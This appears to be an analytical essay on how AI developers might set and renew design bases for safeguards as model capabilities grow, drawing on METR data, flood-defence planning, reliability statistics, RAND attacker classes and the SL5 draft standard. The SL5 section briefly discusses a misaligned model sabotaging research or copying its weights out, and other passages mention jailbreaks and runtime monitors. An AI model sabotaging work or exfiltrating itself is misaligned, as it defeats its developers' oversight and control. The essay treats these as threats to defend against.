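Fitting a logistic curve requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. The revised set has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of these. For Claude Opus 4.5, the central estimate of the time horizon was 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours), with a 95 per cent interval from 170 to 729 minutes. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that interval is roughly the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the horizon doubled or barely changed.

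On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had not published time horizons for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because each timing of an expert on a month-long task takes at least a month of paid work.

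METR introduced longer tasks in November 2026 in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as much longer and more open-ended, though the times humans would take on them are again estimates. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Envelopes for coding ability and research judgement would therefore need separate measurements, and only coding ability has a long series of them.

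### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a developer tests its safeguards against models with m times today's horizon. If the horizon doubles every D days, the margin lasts:

time until exceedance = D × log₂(m)

With m = 4, the horizon reaches the edge of the envelope after two doublings. That takes about 6 months if the doubling time is 89 days, and about 13 months if it is 196 days. Both doubling times come from the same series.

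The choice of rate matters even more when the developer first decides how long its margin must last. American nuclear plants had 18 months to comply with the design-basis threat of 2003. To last that long, a margin has to be about 7 times today's horizon at the slower rate and about 71 times at the faster one. A developer may have some idea of how to test safeguards against a model with 7 times today's horizon, perhaps by giving test attackers more time and better tools, but it's hard to see how it would test them at 71 times.

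These figures assume that the developer knows today's horizon. For a model like Opus 4.6, an envelope of four times the central estimate is 48 hours. If the true horizon was at the top of the interval, 66 hours, the model was already outside this envelope when it was set. If it was at the bottom, 5.3 hours, the margin would last about 9 months at the faster rate and 20 at the slower. A developer can partly manage an uncertain rate of growth by testing every new model, but testing helps less with an uncertain starting point because the uncertainty comes from the test itself.

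### What a clean record can show

Now take the other record, of safeguards in service. Suppose serious failures happen at random at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / t ≈ 3/t

Half a year without a failure cannot exclude a rate of 6 failures a year. At that rate, a system would have about a 5 per cent chance of running that long without failing, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. Lowering this upper bound to 1 in 10,000 per year would take about 30,000 years without a failure.

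Counting conversations instead of years doesn't change the yearly bound, even though a popular AI model handles an enormous number of them. If n conversations in half a year pass without a failure, the bound is 3/n per conversation, and at 2n conversations a year that again gives 6 failures a year. A developer can get a lower bound by running many more attacks in the laboratory than the model will face in service, but then the result depends on how closely the test attacks resemble real ones.

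The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the classic version of this argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They were concerned with software such as an airliner's flight controls, for which the usual target was at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, a test would have to run for three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. They also looked at the question from the side of an observer who begins with no idea of the failure rate and sees no failures in a time t. For that observer:

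chance of no failure in a further time s = t / (t + s)

After half a year without a failure, the chance of another failure-free half-year is only 50 per cent, and the chance of ten more failure-free years is under 5 per cent. These figures are for an observer who knows nothing else about the software, and an engineer with good independent reasons to trust it could be more confident. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, including good development practice and experience with earlier products, and concluded that it could not make up a gap of that size.

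Nuclear engineers also have a short record to work from. The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and confirming that would have taken 60,000 reactor-years of operation, more than anyone had observed. The study built its estimate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, which were common enough to have their own records. But AI safeguards have few standard parts with records like that.

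Airliners did become extremely reliable, though. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that no test or calculation could have established that reliability in advance. Manufacturers achieved it by changing their designs slowly and learning from accidents over a vast number of flights. Next year's aircraft will probably fail about as rarely as last year's because it is nearly the same aircraft. Downer doubts that reactors warrant the same confidence, since there are far fewer of them, their designs vary, and society cannot tolerate the accidents from which engineers would learn what they had missed. If he is right, nuclear power is a weaker model for AI than its detailed regulations make it appear.

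AI models are used heavily but change often, so they meet only half of Downer's conditions. A developer could still keep some safeguards stable while the models change. For example, the same secure storage might protect the weights of several generations of models. Experience with its locks and staff would carry over, although a more valuable model may attract more skilled thieves. Refusal training is part of the model itself, so experience with one generation is much weaker evidence about the next.

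### Is the trend steady enough to design for?

The objection may be misplaced, because although individual models change, the industry might improve them at a steady rate. Engineers can design for a steady trend, as they do for sea-level rise.

There is some evidence for this. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch puts the frontier score's growth at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. A margin of 14 points would last 12 months at the first rate and about 10 at the second, which is a much smaller difference than that between 6 and 13 months.

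But one developer may be improving faster than this trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on eleven weeks that METR staff spent at Anthropic that year, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the assessment's main finding that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). If a developer's scores grew at 1.9 times Epoch's rate, the 14-point margin would last a little over 6 months.

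The finding is fragile. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

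Part of the disagreement is about which models to count. As thezvi points out, someone who looks only at public models can argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress has not changed. The case for acceleration is stronger if the models that Anthropic had not yet released are included. A developer also has to protect its unreleased models, for instance against theft, so if it relies on the trend in public models, it may overestimate how much time it has.

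Forecasts based on these trends have missed in both directions. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. METR's original estimate for GPT-5, released that month, was 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to thezvi, Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

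Cotra's forecast went out of date within weeks. In January 2026, she noted that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. In March, after Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, she wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative", although she did not take the 12 hours literally. Even at the slow doubling time of 196 days, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to between 35 and 40 hours by the end of December, close to the level she had given a 20 per cent chance of exceeding.

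Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. His evidence includes OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that agents working on the company's own research completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. The task length at which these agents succeeded half the time was still only a few hours, eight months after METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

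Naam's claim about the level of ability is better supported than his claim about its growth. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. But agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so at lower success rates the horizon more than doubled in about seven months. This record is also imperfect because, as OpenAI warned, its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved.

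The trend is therefore regular enough to help a developer decide when to test again, but too uncertain to justify skipping that test because the margin looked large a year ago.

### Capability and the frequency of harm

Another reply is that although capabilities are changing quickly, harm need not increase at the same pace. Touzet and colleagues pointed out that capability is only one source of risk. A model with twice the time horizon will therefore not necessarily cause twice as many disasters, and may cause none.

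This is correct, and it means that exceeding a capability envelope is not itself an accident. But a developer who wants to rely on a low frequency of harm needs some way to estimate that frequency, and there is almost no relevant record for rare disasters. Insurers often lack reliable data on AI incidents to predict large losses, according to the economics publication EconoFact. A few years without a disaster are not enough evidence, because the 3/t bound is weak over such a short time and the record comes from less capable models.

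A developer does not need that frequency if it assumes that someone will try to misuse its model, as the NRC assumes an attack. It then needs an upper bound on what the model could contribute to that misuse, and a prompt warning when a new model exceeds that bound.

The warning may come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that judgement on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. At the faster of METR's two rates, the time horizon would have doubled in that time.

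## Design methods for hazards that change over time

Designers of dikes and dams also work with a changing hazard. As the climate warms and cities spread, old flood records become a worse guide to future floods, but engineers must still decide how high to build. They have several methods for deciding without a stable record. Each method needs something in its place, such as a forecast of the change or early warning of it, and AI developers can obtain some of these more easily than others.

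### The dispute over stationarity

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) made the best-known criticism of the old assumption in *Stationarity is dead*. They wrote that water engineers had built their systems on the idea that nature fluctuates within "an unchanging envelope of variability". They argued that climate change had become so large and widespread that planners should stop assuming this by default, but left open what should replace it.

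Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, replied that stationarity is immortal. A stationary river can still vary a great deal from year to year. An engineer who models its probability distribution as changing needs a definite rule for how it changes, justified by logic or physics and confirmed by data. For example, the engineer can justify such a rule with records of how far towns have spread across a river basin, but not with an impression that recent floods look bigger.

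When no rule describes how a hazard changes, *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, 2015) recommends keeping one distribution and making it wide enough to cover the unexplained changes. Suppose a river's yearly peak varies around its average with a standard deviation of 3 feet, and the average itself jumps unpredictably each year with a standard deviation of 4 feet. If the two are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5 feet, and the designer can use that figure every year. Adding a trend would make the result less certain, because the designer would have to estimate more parameters from the same data. If the trend were wrong, it would also bias the result.

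Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'*, accepted much of this. They write a changing hazard as Z = a + bz, where a shifts the average over time, b changes the spread, and z is a random part whose distribution stays fixed, so even their model keeps a stationary component. They disagreed with their critics about what to do while the evidence for a trend is weak. Physics implies that warming must alter the water cycle, even where a river's natural variation still hides the effect, so a planner who waits for statistical proof may fail to prepare for a real trend. They asked whether climate research should "amount to nothing when water decisions are made". They also pointed out that anyone who widens the distribution to allow for climate change is already treating it as changing over time. That seems right, and it leaves less of a dispute than the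 titles suggest, since neither side proposed that engineers stop designing for stated floods.

The upward trend in the capabilities of frontier AI models is clear without a statistical test. A single wide distribution would be a poor choice, because it suits changes that go down about as often as up. But AI also lacks the kind of rule that Montanari and Koutsoyiannis demand. Although more computing power explains part of the growth in capability, there is no established way to calculate from a developer's spending plans whether its next model will be able to help design a virus.

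AI forecasters do have one advantage over climate scientists, which is that they can check their predictions against a new generation of models every few months and quickly find out when they are wrong. Milly and colleagues note that climate scientists have no second Earth to experiment on, and that the climate changes too slowly for them to observe the effect thoroughly before managing it.

### A chance of failure for the whole service life

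Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, show how to keep a numerical design basis when the hazard is changing. The designer states in which years the structure will be in service, and what chance of exceedance is acceptable over all of them together. If p_t is the chance in year t, and one year's floods have no influence on the next year's, then:

chance of at least one exceedance = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ) = 1 − Π(1 − p_t)

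The design life level is the flood height whose chance of being exceeded at least once during the design life equals the accepted chance. If p is the same every year, the formula reduces to the one for return periods.

If the yearly chance of an exceedance starts at 1 in 10,000 and stays there, the chance over ten years is about 0.1 per cent. If it doubles every year, the ten-year chance is about 10 per cent, and the tenth year accounts for roughly half of that. Because the ten-year total doesn't show how the risk is spread across the years, Rootzén and Katz also define a variant that limits the chance in the worst single year.

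In a worked example, an imaginary dike faces yearly peak water levels whose typical height and spread both grow by 0.2 per cent of their starting values each year. To keep the chance of flooding between 2015 and 2064 to 5 per cent, the dike must withstand a water level of 11.5 metres, compared with 10.9 metres if the climate stayed as it was in 2015. For the same chance between 2065 and 2114, it must withstand 12.6 metres. A return period does not work here because it depends on what happens after the dike's service life. The average wait for the first flood above 11.5 metres is 251 years if the trend continues forever and 788 years if it stops in 2064, but the risk between 2015 and 2064 is 5 per cent in both cases.

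The yearly chances come from a fitted trend, which can be imprecise even with a long record. For Manjimup in Western Australia, Rootzén and Katz used 75 winters of rainfall data to estimate the daily amount with a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded over 50 years. Their estimate was 121 millimetres, with a standard error of 36. That error doesn't include uncertainty about the shape of the trend. A straight line and a curve may fit the observed years almost equally well but give quite different projections.

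AI developers can supply one of the formula's two inputs, the service life, because they decide when to retire a model, but they cannot supply the yearly chances. Under the formula, a designer who accepts a 1 per cent chance overall can use the wall in the example for about 100 years if the hazard is constant, for 6 years if it doubles every year, and for 4 if it quadruples. Once the service life is short, a mistake about the growth rate changes the result by only a couple of years. But if the starting chance is actually 1 in 100, the wall reaches the 1 per cent limit in the first year. It is therefore more urgent for a developer to learn how well a safeguard works today than to refine a forecast of the next decade.

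### Triggers, options and lead times

Planners can also give up on choosing one height for the whole century. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, describe a method for doing so:

1. The planners define success and list the actions that could achieve it.
2. For each action, they estimate a "sell-by date", when it will stop being good enough. This only has to be roughly right, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.
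3. They map which actions can follow which, and look for choices that would close off later ones.
4. They choose what to monitor, and set trigger values at which the next action begins.
5. They carry out only what is necessary now, including whatever keeps later options open.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a Dutch lake that stores fresh water. Current policy would be adequate for about 30 years, and modest improvements would add about 10. After that, the Dutch could let the lake rise with the sea, so that it still drains by gravity, or they could hold its level down with large pumps. Choosing the pumps would rule out storing extra fresh water by raising the lake. The researchers simplified the case heavily, and they accept an older warning that nothing planners do in the short term can prove that a planning method works.

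London has used such a plan for longer. According to Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*, engineers designed the Thames Barrier, a movable flood barrier east of the city, to protect against a one-in-1,000-year flood until 2030. GIZ's *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024) adds that they relied on climate assumptions from the early 1970s, and that a major change to the defences takes an estimated 20 to 30 years. Planners therefore need to start such a change decades before the water reaches the defences' limit.

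The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, assumes that the sea will rise 90 centimetres by 2100, but its options can cope with a rise of up to 2.7 metres. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) lists ten indicators that show which scenario is occurring. The agency reviews the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. For each intervention, the planners work backwards from the threshold at which it is needed. They set a "decision point" early enough to allow for the lead time and for uncertainty (*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a 2008 conference paper on the plan). If the indicators depart significantly from the plan's assumptions, the planners must review the plan.

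The first full review changed the dates. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brings forward the deadline for adapting the defences upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for deciding how to replace the Barrier from 2050 to 2040. All the options for replacing it stay open until then. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project* explains that upgrades will take significantly longer than planners had thought, and that some walls need raising sooner. Both changes leave less time to prepare, but the agency discovered them 17 years before the new deadline for the Barrier decision.

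The trigger for a steadily rising hazard is easy to calculate:

trigger = limit − yearly rise × (lead time + delay in noticing)

If a wall is adequate until the sea has risen 90 centimetres, the sea rises 1 centimetre a year, replacement takes 30 years and inspectors measure every 5 years, the decision must come at 55 centimetres. For a capability that doubles every D days, the equivalent is:

trigger = limit ÷ 2^((lead time + delay) / D)

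If D is 89 days, the faster of METR's doubling times, a developer that notices at once and can install a stricter filter in two weeks can wait until its models reach 90 per cent of the limit. If it takes 113 days to notice, as long as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report took to appear, it must act at 37 per cent. In this example, evaluation takes up much more of the warning time than engineering. For secure buildings and hardware, engineering takes longer than evaluation, and SL5, the strictest proposed security level for model weights, has lead times far longer than two weeks.

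The sea rises gradually, but a new model may pass the trigger and the limit at once, with no warning. Unlike London's planners, developers can postpone the hazard by holding a model back until the safeguard is ready. This works only if they also hold it back from internal use where that use is part of the danger. They cannot delay other developers' models, including those whose weights anyone can download for free.

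AI developers can therefore meet most of the requirements of adaptive planning. They have indicators, though imprecise ones, and they can prepare filters and access restrictions before a trigger is reached. However, they lack a dependable interval between reaching the trigger and reaching the limit.

### Carrying confidence from one version to the next

If the safeguard changes along with the hazard, experience with the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) studied a related problem with self-driving cars, whose makers usually start with limited operation and expand it as time passes without an accident. They showed mathematically that this approach can be sound under stated conditions, and how much confidence in safety it justifies.

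In a simplified version of the argument, engineers start out 90 per cent confident that a system has no fault that could cause an accident. They assume the worst about the other 10 per cent, namely that any fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden but common enough to cause trouble soon. Let y be the chance that a faulty system gets through one month without an accident. After r months without one:

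chance of an accident next month = 0.1 × y^r × (1 − y) / (0.9 + 0.1 × y^r)

Since the engineers don't know y, they take the value that makes the result largest. With no record, the chance could be as high as 10 per cent. One good month lowers the maximum to 2.6 per cent, and ten good months lower it to under 0.4 per cent. This is much better than the even odds that Littlewood and Strigini gave an observer who knows nothing about the software. But most of the improvement comes from the initial 90 per cent, which must be based on evidence other than the record.

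If the maker replaces the system after the ten months, the old system's record supports confidence in the new version only as far as the engineers can show that the change was harmless. If they are 99 per cent sure, regardless of the record, that the new version is no worse than the old one, the maximum chance rises to about 1.4 per cent. If they are only 90 per cent sure, it rises to about 10 per cent, and the record is almost no help.

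Engineers can't treat a new version of a system as if it were the old one, even if they are certain that the new one is better. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) proved this in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one*. Suppose an old system has a 10 per cent chance of containing a fault that would cause failure in 99 trials out of 100. After one clean trial, the chance of failure in the next is about 0.1 per cent. The new version has the same 10 per cent chance of containing a fault, but its fault would cause failure in only half of all trials. The new version is better, yet after one clean trial its chance of failure in the next is 2.6 per cent, because the milder fault is more likely to go undetected. Engineers who carry over their beliefs about the old version will therefore be too optimistic about the new one after it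 passes.

The same could happen with refusal training. Suppose crude tricks can get past the refusals of a developer's first model, and testers find them in an afternoon, but only elaborate tricks work on its successor. The successor is safer, but an afternoon of testing that finds no failures is now weaker evidence that there are none. To carry confidence in a safeguard over from one model to the next, the developer needs strong independent reasons to think the safeguard is sound, similar conditions of use, and an argument that the change made nothing worse. Retraining can alter a model's behaviour in ways that no one specified, so this argument is hardest to make for safeguards inside the model.

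### Estimating risk continuously

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes updating the risk estimate throughout a system's life. A monitor would observe everything a deployed AI system receives and does, while treating the system itself as a black box. It would predict the next interaction, measure how surprising the actual one is, and revise its estimate of three hidden risks, which come from the system's datasets, its hardware, and its models and algorithms. The paper defines risk as expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability.

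The monitor is meant to keep each of the three risks within its own budget over a stated period with a stated probability. Suppose the budgets are 3, 2 and 5 units, and the current estimates are 1, 1 and 6. The total of 8 is below the combined budget of 10, but the model's risk of 6 exceeds its budget of 5, so the monitor should intervene, perhaps by restricting how the system may use that model.

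Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that this is a goal and that their guarantees depend on assumptions. The monitor must see all inputs and outputs and be able to intervene. The hidden risks must change more slowly than the system's interactions. The monitor's estimates of the chance of breaking a budget must be calibrated, so that events it rates at 1 per cent happen about 1 per cent of the time.

The assumption of slow change is plausible while one model stays in service. It fails when the developer replaces the model, since the estimate is then based on the retired model's behaviour. CENTRY can start again from an initial rating, but somebody has to assign that rating to a model with no record. Calibration is a harder problem. Banerjee and Raju suggest training the monitor on cases with known causes, from experiments, simulated attacks and incident investigations. That may produce enough examples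 of frequent, mild failures, but too few rare disasters to check whether an estimate of 1 in 10,000 is right. The budgets also differ from a design basis because they set an acceptable level of risk without specifying which attacker or capability the safeguard must withstand.

### A design basis that expires

The design basis could also expire with each model generation. An approval would cover one model and its safeguards, and the developer would have to show again that the safeguards are adequate before using the next model. This applies the dike designers' idea of a stated service life to AI. It is an inference from their methods, not an existing rule.

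Approving each model generation separately is attractive mainly because a model's weights stay the same until somebody retrains it. Between generations, analysts can study a fixed system, as they do with a reactor. Rootzén and Katz considered yearly revision impracticable for many structures, but a developer can change a filter much more easily than a city can move its flood plain. Users find new tools and better techniques after a model's release, so the approval would also need an expiry date that applies even if no successor has arrived.

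Re-approval would mainly delay releases. If a new generation arrives every 75 days, about the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and re-approval takes 30 days after training, users must wait 40 per cent of the interval for each model. If re-approval takes 90 days, the next model is ready before the last has passed, and the developer has to skip generations or test several at once. A developer can reduce the delay by testing unfinished versions during training and by repeating only the parts of the demonstration that the new model affects. It would have to repeat the attacks on the model's refusals every time, but it could keep most of its evidence about locks and staff unless the new model is valuable enough to attract more skilled thieves.

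Frequent approvals also give evaluators more chances to make mistakes. Suppose each approval has a 2 per cent chance of passing an inadequate safeguard. With one approval per generation, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent, if the mistakes are independent. This is the service-life formula with generations in place of years. A hurried re-approval for each generation might be worse than a careful one that covers two generations with a large margin.

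Developers would also have a reason to describe a new model as a minor update. American reactor owners have a similar incentive when they make small changes to their cooling calculations, and the 50 °F rule counters it by adding the changes together. An AI rule could likewise compare each update with the last model that went through full approval, so that a series of small updates would eventually count as a large one.

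The developer would have to re-approve different safeguards at different times. Misuse filters matter once users have access, so re-approving them before release is early enough. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist, so the developer would have to re-approve weight security before training finishes, using a forecast of the model's capabilities.

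## The adversaries and capability levels that AI safeguards are set against now

A developer that approves its safeguards again for each model generation needs a standard to judge them against. Researchers, companies and regulators have already defined several classes of attacker and levels of capability for this purpose. Each definition sets out what a safeguard must withstand, and some also set out what it doesn't have to withstand.

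### RAND's five classes of attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) examined what it would take to stop someone from stealing a frontier model's weights. It chose the weights because they contain the results of the developer's spending on training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. A thief who has them needs little more than the computing power to run the model, which costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The report doesn't cover other dangers, such as misuse through the developer's own service and tampering with the model.

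RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks by the resources behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions of these five "operational capacities" (OC):

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
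| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

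An insider, such as a senior researcher, has far less money than a syndicate but much better access. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against them takes a similar investment.

Each class has a security level with the same number. A system at SL3, for example, can "likely thwart" attackers in OC3. RAND worked out what each level requires in three steps:

1. The researchers listed 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in or a military takeover. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it, or if enough experts vouched for it.
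2. Experts scored how feasible each method was for each class, from 1 to 5, against an average technology company with basic security.
3. The researchers assigned a defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it stops, then adjusted the results with the experts.

Eight of the methods were probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, and RAND accordingly describes an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations in OC5.

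The procedure resembles the NRC staff's screening of weapons and tactics, but anyone can read RAND's attacker numbers and dispute them.

RAND's definitions are less precise about what counts as success. An SL4 system stops "most" standard operations by leading states, and the strongest states can each mount more than 100 such operations a year. If a developer's defences have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each operation, independently of the others, and the developer faces ten while a model is in use, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. RAND warns that its scores apply to a single operation and that repeated attempts raise the total risk, but it doesn't state how many attempts a system at each level should survive.

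AI may also change who belongs in each class. If a model lets one hacker do the work of ten professionals, that hacker has moved from OC2 to OC3. A developer that chose SL2 because only hobbyists and lone hackers were interested in its model would then need a higher level. RAND also thought its scores might understate the threat, partly because most operations by highly resourced states never become public.

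### Guarding ideas as well as weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, applied the same five classes to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. These insights are valuable because the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who learns the latest techniques could skip years of the research behind that improvement.

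Weights are large files that a company can keep on a few servers, while an insight may fit into a conversation and also exists in code, documents and researchers' memories. After consulting 20 experts, the researchers listed 44 methods of attack. Six were new, including drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Several of the 44 were feasible even for OC1, because they rely on mistakes by the defender, such as exposed passwords.

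The main defence is to divide the secrets so that few people know all of them. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third level has formal compartments, and the fourth separates them with encryption, so that a spy who gets a job in one learns little about the others. At the fifth level, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, staff face travel restrictions, and some may live on site. This separation would be hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from different areas.

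Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It sets out what a company would probably need to protect a given secret from a given attacker, but the company or a regulator still has to choose which attacker to defend against. That choice might reasonably be OC4 for the company's weights and OC2 for its insights.

### The adversary in the SL5 standard

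*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest security level, is designed mainly against RAND's OC5, an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security staff from AI companies. The standard is meant mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, whose models would be worth such an effort to a rival state.

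The first version concentrates on work that a company must begin years ahead, such as shielded buildings, secure chips and a system for vetting staff. Chip makers need years to add security features to a design. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a company could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. London's flood planners similarly keep options open for replacing the Thames Barrier. However, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's description of the project, says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, on the present course, AI research will probably be automated before companies can reach it.

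One measure in the draft comes close to the physical limit that nuclear engineers get from a reactor's largest pipe. The weights would sit inside an isolated network, the "Weight Enclave", whose outward connection physically cannot carry more than a set amount of data per second. If the weights take up one terabyte and the connection carries 10 kilobytes a second, even the most skilled attacker would need more than three years to copy them out, by which time the model would be obsolete.

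The limit applies only to what leaves through that connection. Someone might carry out a disk, and an insight is small enough to pass through quickly. An attacker might also collect the model's outputs and use them to train an imitation. The limit also burdens the developer, who would have to use encrypted physical media for larger transfers between enclaves. This might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

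The draft's threat model includes misaligned AI, meaning a model with goals its developer did not intend, which might sabotage research or copy itself out. But Thiergart and colleagues postponed measures specific to this threat to later versions, reasoning that they largely overlap with defences against states. That is convincing for a model that tries to copy itself, since the limit on the connection applies to it as much as to a human thief. It is less convincing for sabotage, because a model that does the company's research has legitimate access to the work it might spoil. The standard is mainly written for a situation in which AI models would do much of that research.

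Thiergart and colleagues also say they don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned.

### Who was outside Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the ASL-3 security standard was meant to prevent the theft of model weights by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with standard techniques. The standard excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups with state-level resources that can develop new kinds of attack.

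Anthropic justified this exclusion by arguing that the attackers would gain little from the model. Before relying on ASL-3, it had to run further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. The NRC instead limits its design-basis threat to what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat. The weakness of Anthropic's reason is that the thief may not be the only user. A state with its own weapons experts might learn little from a model, but if it lost control of the stolen weights or published them, people without that expertise could use them.

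Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded more employees from the threats the standard covers. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone who has access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees with no route to the weights, but no longer covered the researchers and engineers who could reach them most easily. RAND's SL3, which has a similar name, does cover a senior member of the research team. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote. The company first applied ASL-3 to a model eight days after the change took effect.

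Anthropic gave two reasons. First, for biological and similar weapons, the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought theft was less likely to lead to this than a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's refusals on almost any request, and relatively few of its employees could steal the weights. Second, for models that automate research, Anthropic was more worried about sabotage by the model itself than about theft.

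The claim about jailbreaks may well be right, since millions of people can look for one. But even if few people could steal the weights, many could end up using them, because a single employee could publish them. A stronger argument would have been that such an employee is very unlikely to do so, but the changelog contains no estimate of that likelihood.

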